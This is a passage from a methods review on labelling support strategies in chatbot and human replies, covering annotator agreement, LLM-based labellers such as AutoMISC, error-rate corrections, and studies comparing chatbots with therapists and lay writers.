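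That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about strategy labels, because every text in Wu's study was already meant as a reflection and nobody had to distinguish reflection from validation or paraphrase. Many people without counselling training can read carefully enough to tell whether a reflection contradicts what the client said. Labelling strategies requires a different skill, which is knowing where a scheme draws the line between validation and endorsement.

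The other studies suggest that laypeople's performance depends heavily on the task. Inaba's crowd workers reached a kappa similar to that of experts in other studies. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study did far worse than the trained annotators at grading the same behaviours, but each lay rater saw only the three replies to a single post, so they had little chance to practise.

So a study shouldn't rule out annotators because they aren't counsellors. It is more useful to give candidates the codebook and some practice replies, then test them on the distinctions that matter to the study, because someone who reliably separates questions from suggestions may still miss most endorsements.

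### Remedies and what they cost

Trial coding is the obvious first step. Annotators compare their labels after each batch and revise the codebook. This can be slow, and Chu and colleagues needed ten rounds.

Repeated discussion between annotators can produce agreement that other people can't reproduce. After ten rounds, two annotators share many habits that aren't written in the codebook. A stricter test is to give the codebook to someone who wasn't in the discussions and compare their labels with the original annotators' on new replies.

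Merging categories is quicker, and nearly always improves agreement when the merged categories are the ones people confuse. Suppose two annotators sort 100 replies into validation, endorsement and neither. They agree on 30 validations, 10 endorsements and 40 neithers. In the other 20 replies, one chooses validation and the other endorsement, with each annotator choosing validation in 10. Their kappa is 0.69. Merging validation and endorsement into "supportive" raises it to 1, but the team can no longer tell whether the chatbot comforts its users or takes their side, which may have been what the study set out to learn.

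Another option is adjudication, in which a third person settles the disagreements or the two annotators discuss them until they agree. Almajed and ALdayel had a third reviewer check the labels. Adjudication gives every reply a final label, which many kinds of analysis need. However, it takes up the time of the most experienced people on the team, and the label may only reflect the view of whoever is most senior or most persistent. The team should calculate kappa before adjudication, because the final labels don't show how often the annotators agreed independently.

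Allowing a second label works well for replies that use two strategies, but it also makes it easier for annotators to match. If two annotators each picked one of seven labels at random, they would match 14% of the time. If each picked two, they would share at least one label 52% of the time. A kappa that counts second labels is comparable with an ordinary one only if its correction for chance accounts for the higher rate of chance matches.

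Extra labels also complicate automatic labelling. Manuvinakurike and colleagues considered letting annotators record every process that applied, but thought this would make it hard to build a classifier. Dividing the text into segments may work better. When they gave their classifier segments marked by people, its accuracy on processes of change rose from 41% to 49%. In practice, a person or program would have to find those segments first.

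When a reply can have several labels, blanks can also make agreement look too low, because a blank may mean either that no label applies or that the annotator skipped the reply. The third annotator of the Hemingway novel labelled only about a tenth of the sentences. When Ohman and Koufakou counted the blanks as "no emotion", this annotator's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 sentences the annotator had labelled, it was between 0.38 and 0.40. Some of that increase was due to the sentences themselves, because the other two annotators also agreed more on them. Still, most of the apparent disagreement came from sentences the third annotator hadn't labelled. A form that requires a yes or no for every strategy would prevent this confusion, but annotators would have to click much more.

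A team can keep every annotator's label for a reply instead of reducing them to one. Suppose three annotators label 90 replies, and each time two see validation and one sees endorsement. A majority vote gives 90 validations and no endorsements, while keeping all the votes shows that a third of the judgements were endorsement. This method needs several annotators for every reply. Even with three, the share of votes for a label can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or one, which is a crude estimate of how people in general would read the reply.

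Keeping the votes doesn't necessarily produce a better classifier either. Ohman and Koufakou trained one language model on the share of votes each emotion received and another on yes-or-no labels, where one vote was enough for a yes. The yes-or-no model was slightly better at predicting which emotions were present, scoring 0.62 out of 1 against 0.59. The model trained on vote shares gave probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, as expected, since it had learned from those votes. Each result comes from a single training run.

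### Is disagreement error or information?

Ohman and Koufakou argue that, careless work aside, disagreement between annotators often means that a text is open to interpretation. Removing the disagreement would then throw away information about how people read the text. Researchers have usually treated disagreement as error, assuming that there is a correct label and that an annotator who misses it needs better training or a clearer codebook.

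Ben Khalifa and colleagues support this second view. They used features such as clear intention, sufficient context and emotional words to predict whether agreement on an utterance would be low, medium or high. The predictions were right 58% to 84% of the time, depending on the dataset, which suggests that disagreement isn't purely random. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared these results with always guessing the most common level, which might also have done quite well because most utterances had medium or low agreement.

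Treating every disagreement as information can inflate models' scores. Ben Khalifa and colleagues also tested eight language models and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the human labels. The models scored between 74% and 93% on the dataset where people agreed least. More answers count as correct when annotators disagree more, so a confusing scheme or a careless annotator would make the models look better.

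Treating disagreement as error is right more often for support strategies than for emotions. Whether a line from a novel is sad or fearful may depend entirely on how readers take it. But whether "Have you thought of telling him?" counts as a question or a suggestion depends on a rule that the research team can write down. If the codebook has no such rule, the disagreement is evidence that it needs one, and keeping both labels would leave the rule missing.

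Other disagreements remain even when the rules are clear. One annotator may read "That must have been hard, with him behaving like that" as only sympathy, while another reads it as accepting that he behaved badly, which would make it an endorsement as well. The wording supports both readings, and users would probably disagree in the same way.

The practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask the annotators why they chose their labels. If one of them says "I misread it", the label was an error. If they cite different rules, or can't find one that applies, the problem is in the codebook. If each accepts that the other's reading is reasonable, the reply is ambiguous, and the spread of labels is worth keeping. Doing this for thousands of replies is impractical, but 50 disagreements would be enough to show which kind is most common.

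### Why high agreement is not enough

Ohman and Koufakou point out that annotators can consistently agree on the wrong label. This can happen when a codebook defines a category badly. Suppose it defines a reflection as any sentence that begins "It sounds like". Kappa will be close to 1, because annotators only have to look at three words. But they will label the suggestion "It sounds like you should leave him" as a reflection and miss real reflections such as "You were hoping he'd apologise."

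Annotators also tend to agree most on the categories that need the least interpretation. They agreed most on neutral utterances in the emotion datasets and on questions in AnnoMI. A team that kept only its most reliable categories could accurately count how often a chatbot asks questions or says hello, but know very little about how it responds to someone's feelings.

If two trained annotators can't agree on which replies contain an endorsement, a difference of a few percentage points between two chatbots may mean nothing. But endorsement is still worth measuring, because a chatbot that takes the user's side on little evidence could make a quarrel worse. When a category matters but is hard to label, it is better to spend money on clearer examples and more annotators than to replace it with one that is easier to agree on.

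## Using a language model to assign the labels

Hiring more annotators is affordable for a few hundred replies, but not for hundreds of thousands. Inaba had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label 306,495 counsellor utterances, of which the two crowd workers labelled only 318. An LLM labeller is a language model prompted to assign strategy labels. It follows written rules much as an annotator does, but without the meetings where annotators can ask what a rule means, and one badly worded rule can produce thousands of wrong labels before anybody notices.

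### Writing the prompt

The prompt starts with the codebook's definitions and tie-breaking rules. Like human annotators, a model needs more than the strategy names, because researchers use those names in different senses and the model would probably mix them up.

The labels depend on the prompt's rules for close cases, and two published prompts differ on these. Inaba's counts "Have you tried anything so far?" as an open question. The prompt in Ali (2025), *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, would make it closed, because it counts any question that could be answered with yes or no as closed, even if such an answer would be awkward. Ali added this rule because the model had been labelling too many questions as open. Either rule works, but figures produced under different rules aren't comparable.

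The prompt also needs some of the earlier conversation. Ali varied the amount when using GPT-4.1 to choose between 19 counsellor codes. Accuracy was 64% with no earlier turns, 70% with two, and 64% with twenty. A little context helped because motivational interviewing treats advice differently if the client has agreed to hear it, and clients usually agree a turn or two beforehand. Ali suggests that longer extracts drew the model's attention to less relevant material. The best amount probably differs between schemes, so this test is worth repeating. The prompt should leave out the user's next message, which human annotators shouldn't see either.

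The model also needs a way to abstain. The prompts by Inaba and Ali have an "other" category, but it is for greetings, session management and the like. A model that can't determine whether a sentence is a validation or an endorsement still has to pick one. With an "unclear" option, such replies would go to a person.

The team then has to report how often the model abstained, because its accuracy on the replies it labelled isn't comparable with the accuracy of a model that had to label every reply. Suppose it abstains on 100 of 1,000 replies and labels 810 of the other 900 correctly, which is 90%. If it had guessed on the 100 difficult replies and got 40 right, its accuracy on all 1,000 would have been 85%.

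Finally, the prompt fixes the format of the answer, so that a program can read it and reject any label that isn't on the list. Both prompts also require a short explanation, and Inaba's requires the model to name the labels it considered and rejected. These explanations may not show how the model reached its answer, but they can help researchers quickly find a rule that it keeps misapplying.

### Checking the labels

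People then label a sample of the same replies without seeing the model's answers. This sample should not include replies the team used to write the prompt, or the model will look more accurate than it is.

Suppose people find a reframing in 40 of 200 replies. The model labels 30 replies as reframing, and 24 of those are among the 40.

- Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct: 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80.
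- Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found: 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two, and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.69.

Accuracy would be 89% even though the model missed 16 of the 40 reframings, because it was right about most of the replies without one. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal those misses, so the team needs precision and recall for each strategy. Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, gives a rare strategy as much weight as a common one.

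As an extra check, a second model can relabel some of the conversations. This can show which results depend on the choice of model, but not which model is right. In their study of companion chatbots, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel a fifth of the conversations that Gemini had labelled. The two models gave the same label to 86.5% of user turns but only 75.6% of chatbot turns. Changing the model altered three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the amount of context did.

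### AutoMISC

AutoMISC is the most fully documented LLM labeller for counselling, and it applies codes from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, built it to assess MIBot, a chatbot that helps smokers work towards a decision to quit. They recruited 106 smokers online to talk to MIBot. GPT-4o both wrote the chatbot's replies and labelled them.

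AutoMISC first splits each turn into utterances, which are complete thoughts and can be shorter than a sentence. It then gives each of the chatbot's utterances one of five labels, using up to five earlier turns as context: reflection, question, other behaviour consistent with motivational interviewing (such as affirming or advising with permission), inconsistent behaviour (such as confronting or advising without permission), and other. It labels the smokers' utterances as change talk, sustain talk or neutral.

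Four people labelled ten of the conversations to check the language model's labels. Two were clinicians with long experience of motivational interviewing, and two were engineering students with no training in it. The ten conversations contained 821 utterances, 580 from the chatbot and 241 from smokers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68 for the counsellor codes and 0.67 for the client codes.

Those two figures describe agreement across the group, so they don't show how well the model did. Kappa between AutoMISC and the two clinicians was 0.63 and 0.58 for the counsellor codes, and 0.63 and 0.69 for the client codes. Across all pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.81, so AutoMISC's agreement with the clinicians on the chatbot's utterances was towards the lower end.

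AutoMISC labelled 98% of MIBot's utterances as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in demonstrations of good counselling by people and 48% in demonstrations of bad counselling. But utterances coded as "support" count as consistent, and the prompt defines support as sympathetic comments that "agree or side with the client". A chatbot that endorsed everything its users said could therefore score close to 100%.

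Ali later rebuilt AutoMISC with GPT-4.1 and all 19 counsellor codes. Four students made a new set of reference labels for the 821 utterances. Their agreement was below the target kappa of 0.6 on the first five conversations. They then spent two hours resolving their differences with the clinicians and reached the target on the next five. Compared with these labels, the model put about four in five of the chatbot's utterances into the correct one of six broad groups. It chose the correct one of the 19 codes 68% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.42.

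These results are probably a little too high, because Ali had revised the prompts and chosen the settings using the same 821 utterances. On the AnnoMI demonstrations, AutoMISC matched the practitioners' labels for 65% of counsellor turns. Some of the mismatches come from converting one scheme's codes into the other's, so the true figure for new conversations may lie between 65% and the earlier results.

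### From 25% accuracy in 2024

Early attempts were much less accurate. In *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems*, Chu, Liao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 draft labels for 28,762 utterances from *In Treatment*, a television drama about a psychotherapist. The model labelled the emotion in every utterance and the strategy in each of the therapist's utterances. Its overall accuracy was about 25%, and graduate students had to check and correct the drafts.

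GPT-3.5's result is worse than it sounds, because a program that always answered "neutral" for emotion and "interpretation" for strategy would have matched about half of all the labels. About 60% of the final emotion labels were "neutral", and 26% of the strategy labels were "interpretation". However, some of GPT-3.5's errors may have been reasonable readings of the words, since the graduate students also watched the video and could see when an angry-looking line was spoken calmly.

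Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but prompts have improved too. In Ali's tests, GPT-4.1 was 56% accurate when it chose directly from the 19 codes without any context, and 68% accurate when it was given three earlier turns and chose a broad group before choosing a code. Two smaller models that ran on a laptop scored 56% and 50% with the second procedure, so the procedure raised accuracy by about as much as using the larger model did. Nobody has tried GPT-3.5 with the newer prompts, so we can't say how much of the improvement since 2024 is due to better models and how much to better prompts.

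Some versions of the task are still hard, and one labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to another's, even when both use the same labels. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) used a model that processes audio to label what college students said in five recorded counselling sessions about drinking. Accuracy was 52.6%, even though there were only three possible labels and the final one was a majority vote over 12 answers. AutoMISC reached 88% with the same three labels on typed messages. Han and colleagues used a smaller model and gave it each utterance without the surrounding conversation, which probably explains part of the difference.

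### How a good average hides a bad category

AutoMISC labels four in five utterances correctly, but its performance differs greatly between the groups. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for each group, calculated from the matches and mismatches that Ali reports.

| Group | Utterances in the reference labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 154 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
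| Advice, concerns and information, with permission | 66 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Greetings, transitions and other | 73 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Complex reflections, affirmations, support, reframes and statements that the choice is the client's | 151 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Simple reflections | 134 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Advice, concerns, warnings and orders without permission, and confrontation | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

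Questions are common and easy to recognise, so they raise the average. The model missed 43% of the 134 simple reflections, mostly by labelling them as complex reflections (39) or affirmations (13).

These mistakes would make the chatbot seem to interpret and praise its users nearly twice as much as it did. Under the reference labels, 42 of its 176 reflections (24%) were complex, while under AutoMISC's labels 65 of 148 (44%) were. AutoMISC counted 56 affirmations, compared with 30 in the reference labels. The AnnoMI practitioners also had trouble telling simple reflections from complex ones, so the model's difficulty isn't unusual. But its errors were mostly in one direction, so a larger sample wouldn't cancel them out.

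The last row has a different problem, which is that only two utterances in the sample were inconsistent with motivational interviewing. The model identified one of them. Two utterances are far too few to estimate recall, though the claim of 98% consistency depends on that recall. The sample also contained only one reframe, which the model missed. A sample with extra examples of rare strategies, like the one Chi and colleagues used for endorsement, would be a better test.

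### Correcting a rate for known errors

If a team knows a labeller's precision and recall for a strategy, it can estimate how common the strategy really is:

estimated true rate = observed rate × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the model labels 50 of 1,000 replies as pushback or referral, an observed rate of 5%. With a precision of 0.90, 45 of those labels are correct. With a recall of 0.30, those 45 are 30% of the real cases, so there are 45 ÷ 0.30 = 150 real cases. The estimated true rate is 15%, three times the observed rate.

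These values are close to real ones. When Chu and colleagues compared Gemini's labels for pushback and referral with their own, precision was 0.85 to 0.92 and recall was 0.29 to 0.34, depending on whose labels they took as correct. They reported this category in 2.1% of chatbot turns and therefore treat that rate as a lower bound. The correction would raise it to about 6%.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so the team still doesn't know which replies contain the other 105 cases. It also has to adjust the totals for the other strategies, because the model counted the missing cases under them. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the model labelled many missing cases as emotional validation, which made the chatbots seem more comforting and less challenging than they were.

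### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that precision and recall are the same in the new replies as in the validation sample. Precision usually changes when the strategy is rarer or more common, for the same reason that human annotators' positive labels are less trustworthy for rare strategies. In the example, the model wrongly labelled 5 of the 850 replies without the strategy, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. The table shows what happens if that rate and the recall of 0.30 stay the same for other chatbots and the team still multiplies the model's count by three.

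| True rate | Observed rate | Actual precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.61 | 4.4% |
| 15% | 5.0% | 0.90 | 15% |
| 40% | 12.4% | 0.97 | 37% |

The correction overestimates the rare strategy by almost half and slightly underestimates the common one. A different formula avoids this:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

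It gives the right answer in all three rows. The team should also use it if they added extra examples of a strategy to the validation sample, since precision will be higher there than in ordinary replies. Chu and colleagues didn't draw their sample purely at random, so the 6% above may be too high.

Neither formula helps if recall differs between chatbots. Recognising pushback is very different from recognising a referral, and the earlier breakdown showed mostly referrals from GPT-4.1 and mostly pushback from Character.AI. Suppose a model finds 60% of referrals but only 20% of pushback, with a precision of 0.90 for both. An observed rate of 5% would then mean a true rate of 7.5% for a chatbot that only refers people and 22.5% for one that only pushes back. Applying the same correction to both would give them the same estimated rate. Validating the labeller separately on each chatbot solves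 this but takes more human labelling.

Small samples are the most common obstacle. If the recall of 0.30 came from finding 6 out of 20 real cases, the true recall could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.52. The corrected rate would then be between 9% and 31%, so reporting it as 15% would be misleading.

### Models that label model-written replies

One objection to using GPT-4o to label its own replies is that it may miss the same problems when labelling as it does when writing. For example, it could write, "It makes sense to be hurt when he meant to humiliate you," which accepts the user's claim about the man's intent, and then label the sentence only as validation. The labels would then not show that the chatbot was endorsing its users' accounts.

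Using a labeller from another company gives some protection. Chu and colleagues used Gemini to label replies by GPT-4.1, among others, and their main results held when Claude did the labelling. But models from different companies can share biases. *HEART* had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judge which of two supportive replies was better. The models agreed with one another in 85.9% of comparisons, but with people in only 78.7%. When they differed from people, they more often preferred warm but generic replies. The models were choosing between replies rather than labelling strategies, but a shared bias toward warm wording could easily affect validation labels too.

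Checks by experts are a better answer. AutoMISC's agreement with the clinicians shows that it wasn't just favouring its own style, and Chi and colleagues also checked their two language models against annotators with clinical training. AutoMISC also found plenty of inconsistent behaviour in the demonstrations of bad counselling, so it can detect confrontation and unwanted advice when people write the lines. It is still unclear whether it would detect a politer version from GPT-4o, because the clinicians' sample contained almost no examples.

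A direct test would compare the labeller's recall on replies by people and replies by chatbots. Suppose both endorse the user's account in 20% of replies, but the labeller finds 70% of the endorsements written by people and 40% of those written by chatbots. Ignoring false positives, the measured rates would be 14% for people and 8% for chatbots. Chatbots would appear to endorse the user's account less often only because the labeller missed more of their endorsements.

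### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Inaba reported a kappa of 0.71 and 0.69 between Gemini and the two crowd workers, and 0.67 between the workers. The difference is small for 318 utterances and could be chance, but even a large difference wouldn't prove that the model labels better than a person.

Suppose two annotators and a model label 100 replies. 80 are easy, and all three label them correctly. Another 10 contain an endorsement hidden in a validation, which only the first annotator notices. The last 10 contain a suggestion worded as a question, which only the second annotator notices. The model gives the other 20 replies the obvious but wrong label.

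| | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two annotators | 80% |
| Agreement between the model and either annotator | 90% |
| Replies each annotator labels correctly | 90% |
| Replies the model labels correctly | 80% |

The model agrees with each annotator more than they agree with each other, yet it makes twice as many mistakes as either of them. It always chooses the obvious reading, and at least one annotator chooses that reading every time. A model that avoids the annotators' careless mistakes would also agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, but it would be more accurate than they are.

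To find out whether the model's higher agreement reflects better labelling, the annotators have to settle each reply they disagreed on using the codebook, without seeing the model's label. It does reflect better labelling if the model's labels match most of those decisions. The annotators should also recheck some replies that they and the model all labelled the same way, because all three labels may be wrong.

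## Comparing chatbots and people by the strategies they use

A chatbot can use each strategy as often as a person does but at different points in the conversation, so the two can look the same in one summary of the labels and quite different in another. For example, a user whose father has just had a serious diagnosis sends two messages describing how frightened they are, then two asking what to say to the doctor. A friend answers the four messages with two validations and then two suggestions, while a chatbot answers them with two suggestions and then two validations.

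| Summary | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of suggestions | 2 of 4 turns | 2 of 4 turns |
| Variety of the mix | Two strategies, equally often | Two strategies, equally often |
| Order | Validation, validation, suggestion, suggestion | Suggestion, suggestion, validation, validation |
| Suggestions when the user is frightened | 0 of 2 turns | 2 of 2 turns |

The two differ in the order of their strategies, but not in frequency or variety. Order doesn't show which is better, because another user might ask about the doctor first and admit to being frightened later. For that user, starting with suggestions would make sense. Only the measure in the last row connects the strategy to what the user had just said. It also needs the most data, since a team with seven labels for replies and five for users' messages has to estimate 35 rates instead of seven.

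### How often a strategy appears

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called BOLT and compared how often four models and human therapists used 13 kinds of therapist behaviour. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2) are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example of what researchers can and can't conclude from frequencies.

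The human comparison data came from 259 transcripts of public videos, mostly of motivational interviewing. Earlier researchers had rated 155 as high quality and 104 as low quality. Chiu and colleagues gave each model a real transcript that stopped after a client's message and had it write the therapist's next turn. They also had the models hold whole conversations with clients played by GPT-4. A GPT-based labeller identified the behaviours in each reply, with a macro F1 of 0.58 for therapist behaviours. The team then checked whether each model fell on the high-quality or low-quality side of the average human therapist.

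The biggest difference was in problem-solving, which means offering solutions to the client's problem. Therapists in the low-quality sessions did this 9.2 percentage points more often than those in the high-quality sessions. GPT-4 exceeded the low-quality sessions by 27.3 points, GPT-3.5 by 18.5, and the two Llama models by 15.3 and 3.9. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resembled low-quality therapy. This may understate the difference for GPT-4's problem-solving, since its gap from the low-quality sessions was about three times the gap between the low-quality and high-quality sessions.

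Results for the other behaviours were more mixed. Like therapists in the high-quality sessions, all four models reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist. GPT-4 was on the low-quality side for six of the 13 behaviours, on the high-quality side for four and too close to average to classify for three. The larger Llama model was on the high-quality side for five and the low-quality side for four. When Chiu and colleagues averaged their results for frequency, order and response to clients, three of the four models had more results on the high-quality side than on the low-quality side.

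One behaviour that counted against the models was "normalizing", a category that combines validating, empathising and reassuring. It was 5.4 points more common in the low-quality sessions, and GPT-4 used it 24.9 points more often than the average therapist. The quality ratings are based on the principles of motivational interviewing, so someone who came to a chatbot for comfort after losing a job might disagree that this is a fault.

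How often a model uses each strategy also depends on the prompt. Chiu and colleagues told the models to act as professional therapists. When they added an instruction to focus less on possible solutions, GPT-4's rate of problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, though GPT-3.5's barely changed. Any reported rate of advice for GPT-4 is therefore specific to the prompt used.

A newer study, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), compared chatbots with therapists who answered the same messages. Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote two scripts, one about a couple and their parents and the other about depression that leads to suicidal thoughts. In May 2024 they sent the messages to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI. Seventeen licensed therapists then typed their own replies. Each script continued the same way whatever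 the reply, so differences in the replies couldn't come from differences in the user.

The first three rows of the table give averages across both scripts. The last two rows give counts divided by the number of words.

| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests for more detail per 1,000 words | 16.8 | 2.4 |
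| Suggestions per 1,000 words | 7.6 | 5.2 |

The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists, but fewer per word. The count better reflects what a user has to deal with, while the rate per word describes how the writer divided up the reply. The rate may be too low for the chatbots, because the raters coded whole messages and may have counted a list of things to try as one suggestion.

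The result for questions is more reliable because it holds with or without adjusting for length. The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much as the therapists but asked for more detail roughly half as often.

Whether chatbots give more advice than people also depends on which people they are compared with. In the first of two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 27 paid writers with degrees in psychology or a related field answered posts from Reddit. They gave advice in 88.6% of their replies, while the three models did so in 89.1% to 99.0%. The writers had only one chance to reply, whereas a therapist who expects an answer can ask a question first and give advice later. This would explain some of the difference between these writers and the therapists in the other studies.

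### How varied the mix is

Variety means how evenly someone uses the available strategies. *HEART* used 300 conversations based on ESConv, each ending where the supporter was due to speak. For each one, three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians wrote their own replies, as did a range of language models. All were told to write one to three sentences, so the human and model replies differed less in length than in most studies. An LLM then labelled each reply with the strategies it contained, out of 15.

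For each of the 15 strategies, the researchers calculated the percentage of replies that used it. They then took the standard deviation of these percentages, which measures how far they typically are from their average and would be zero if a writer used every strategy equally often. The standard deviation was 16.3 for the human writers and about 21 to 23 for the four families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the models.

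The instructions may explain part of this difference. The models were instructed to acknowledge feelings, so a model that did this in nearly every reply was following its prompt. The instructions for the human writers emphasised a natural, speech-like tone. The overlap between the categories for emotional validation, normalising and avoiding judgement would then exaggerate the effect. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions and merge those three categories before calculating the standard deviation.

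The human figure also combines the habits of 12 people. If half of them only validated and the other half only asked questions, the combined mix would be even, though each user would get the same strategy every time. The figures for the models combine several versions from one company, which probably resemble one another more than 12 strangers do. Researchers would have to calculate the standard deviation for each writer separately to find out whether a person is more varied than a chatbot.

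The standard deviation also depends on how many strategies each reply contains. Suppose one writer uses three strategies in 90%, 60% and 30% of replies, and another uses them in 45%, 30% and 15%. The proportions are the same, but the standard deviation is 24.5 for the first writer and 12.2 for the second. People who use fewer strategies per reply would therefore seem to use them more evenly. Converting the percentages into shares of all the labels before comparing them solves this problem.

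Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest, because they work for Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris 4.0. That model came second in *HEART*'s ranking of supportive replies, with 1,604 points to GPT-5's 1,612. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the ranking. The commercial interest matters less for the figures on variety, because Polaris isn't in any of the four families.

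### The order of strategies

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the order of strategies by turning each reply into a string of letters, one for each strategy, and merging identical letters that were next to each other. Suppose a student who has failed an exam gets this reply: "I'm so sorry. You revised for months, and anyone would be upset. You could ask to see your marked paper. Most colleges allow it. You said you ran out of time on the last part. One exam won't decide your career. Email your tutor this week."

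In their scheme, the reply consists of an emotional expression (X), paraphrasing (P), validation (V), advice (A), information (I), more paraphrasing (P), a reappraisal (R) and more advice (A), which gives the string XPVAIPRA. The researchers looked for a template that would fit as many strings and cover as much of each one as possible. The table shows how their template matches this reply from left to right. E stands for empowerment, or affirmation.

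| Part of the template | Letters it accepts | Letters matched |
|---|---|---|
| Optional opening | One X | X |
| Introduction | Any run of P and V | PV |
| Optional remark | One X or E | None |
| Practical block | Any run of A, I and P | AIP |
| Emotional block | Any run of V, X, E and R | R |
| Practical block | Any run of A, I and P | A |

The full template has one more emotional block and one more practical block, but a reply can stop earlier as long as no letters are left over, so this reply matches. A reply that began "The same thing happened to me" would fail at the first letter because the template has no place for self-disclosure.

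In the first study, the template matched 83% to 90% of the three models' replies, and on average covered 85% to 92% of each matching reply. It matched only 40% of the paid writers' replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues had developed the template on these same replies, so a good fit was expected. In their second study, they tested it on newer models from the same families, using their replies to 1,000 new posts. It matched 60% to 83% of these replies, which is a fairer estimate of how well it works.

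For the human replies in the second study, the researchers used the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. The template matched only 6% of these comments. One reason is that 68% of the Reddit users shared their own experience, compared with 17% of the paid writers. The researchers had asked the paid writers to reply as a close friend and be as empathic as they could, while the Reddit users had chosen to comment on their own.

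The paid writers were closer to the models than to the Reddit users in which strategies they used often and which they used rarely. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 with the models and 0.37 with the Reddit users. Gueorguieva and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the paid writers used AI. Also, people labelled the replies in the first study, while a language model labelled them in the second. Even so, "people" is too vague a description of a comparison group. A company that wants its chatbot to respond like a thoughtful friend would learn little from comparing it with the top comment on Reddit.

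A low match also doesn't prove that people's replies are varied, because the researchers designed the template to describe the most common pattern in the models' replies. Someone who answered every post with a story about their own life and then some advice would be predictable but would never match it. To show that people are less formulaic, the researchers would also have to find the template that best fits the human replies and compare how much each template covers.

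The template tests order only loosely, because after the introduction its practical and emotional blocks together accept seven of the ten strategies in almost any sequence. The other three are questions, self-disclosure and offers of personal help. The models in the first study never disclosed anything about themselves, and at most 11% of any model's replies contained a question. Much of the gap between models and people may therefore come from which strategies they used rather than how they arranged them. Researchers could check this by shuffling the letters after the introduction and counting how many replies still match the template.

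### How replies depend on what the user has said

The BOLT results show that the gap between chatbots and therapists can depend on the user's message, which researchers can miss if they only count strategies. GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 points more often than the average therapist across all turns, but only 18.1 points more often after clients had shared negative emotions. By this standard, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model all gave upset clients too much advice, but the excess was smaller than with clients in general.

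The basic calculation is a simple proportion:

chance of a strategy = replies to a type of message that use the strategy ÷ all replies to that type of message

If users express distress 200 times and the chatbot responds with advice 60 times, the chance of advice after distress is 30%. Chu and colleagues estimated these chances for GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika from about 47,000 user and chatbot turns. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain a series of choices and converts them into probabilities. Overall, this method predicted the chatbots' next replies about as well as simple counting did. It was better for rare types of message, where counting gives a chance of zero to any strategy that happens not to appear in the small sample.

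When users asked for help with a personal problem, all three platforms most often gave practical support, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They differed much more when users expressed what Chu and colleagues call internal distress, such as anxiety or hopelessness with no outside cause. GPT-4.1 was then more likely to give practical support, by 25 points over Character.AI and 30 points over Replika. Replika most often asked a follow-up question. Character.AI had no dominant response, though it was 11 points more likely than GPT-4.1 to offer only validation.

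A single overall frequency would have hidden this, because about two-thirds of the users' turns expressed no distress, request for help or significant belief. The overall figures therefore mostly describe how the chatbots handle small talk, roleplay and ordinary questions.

Despite the number of turns, the comparison between platforms is weak because the conversations came from different sources. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 participants chatted with it weekly for four weeks. Character.AI and Replika users chose which of their own chats to donate, and may have left out the most embarrassing or upsetting ones. The 47 Replika conversations had a median of 30 turns but a mean of 564, so a few very long chats supplied most of the Replika data. The Character.AI chats involved 112 different characters, which could be why that platform seemed to have no consistent style.

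The topics differed too. On Character.AI, one group of conversations was about coding and another about personal matters. When users expressed no vulnerability, the chatbot was 46 points less likely to give practical support in the personal conversations than in the coding ones. This gap was larger than any the researchers found between platforms. Chu and colleagues sensibly describe their results as differences between datasets and settings, not just between chatbots.

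The labels may also make GPT-4.1 look less comforting than it was, because a turn that validated the user's feelings and then gave advice counted only as practical support.

The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether a friend or counsellor would have given less advice. Researchers could find out by showing people the same conversations up to the same points and asking them to write the next turn, as *HEART* did.

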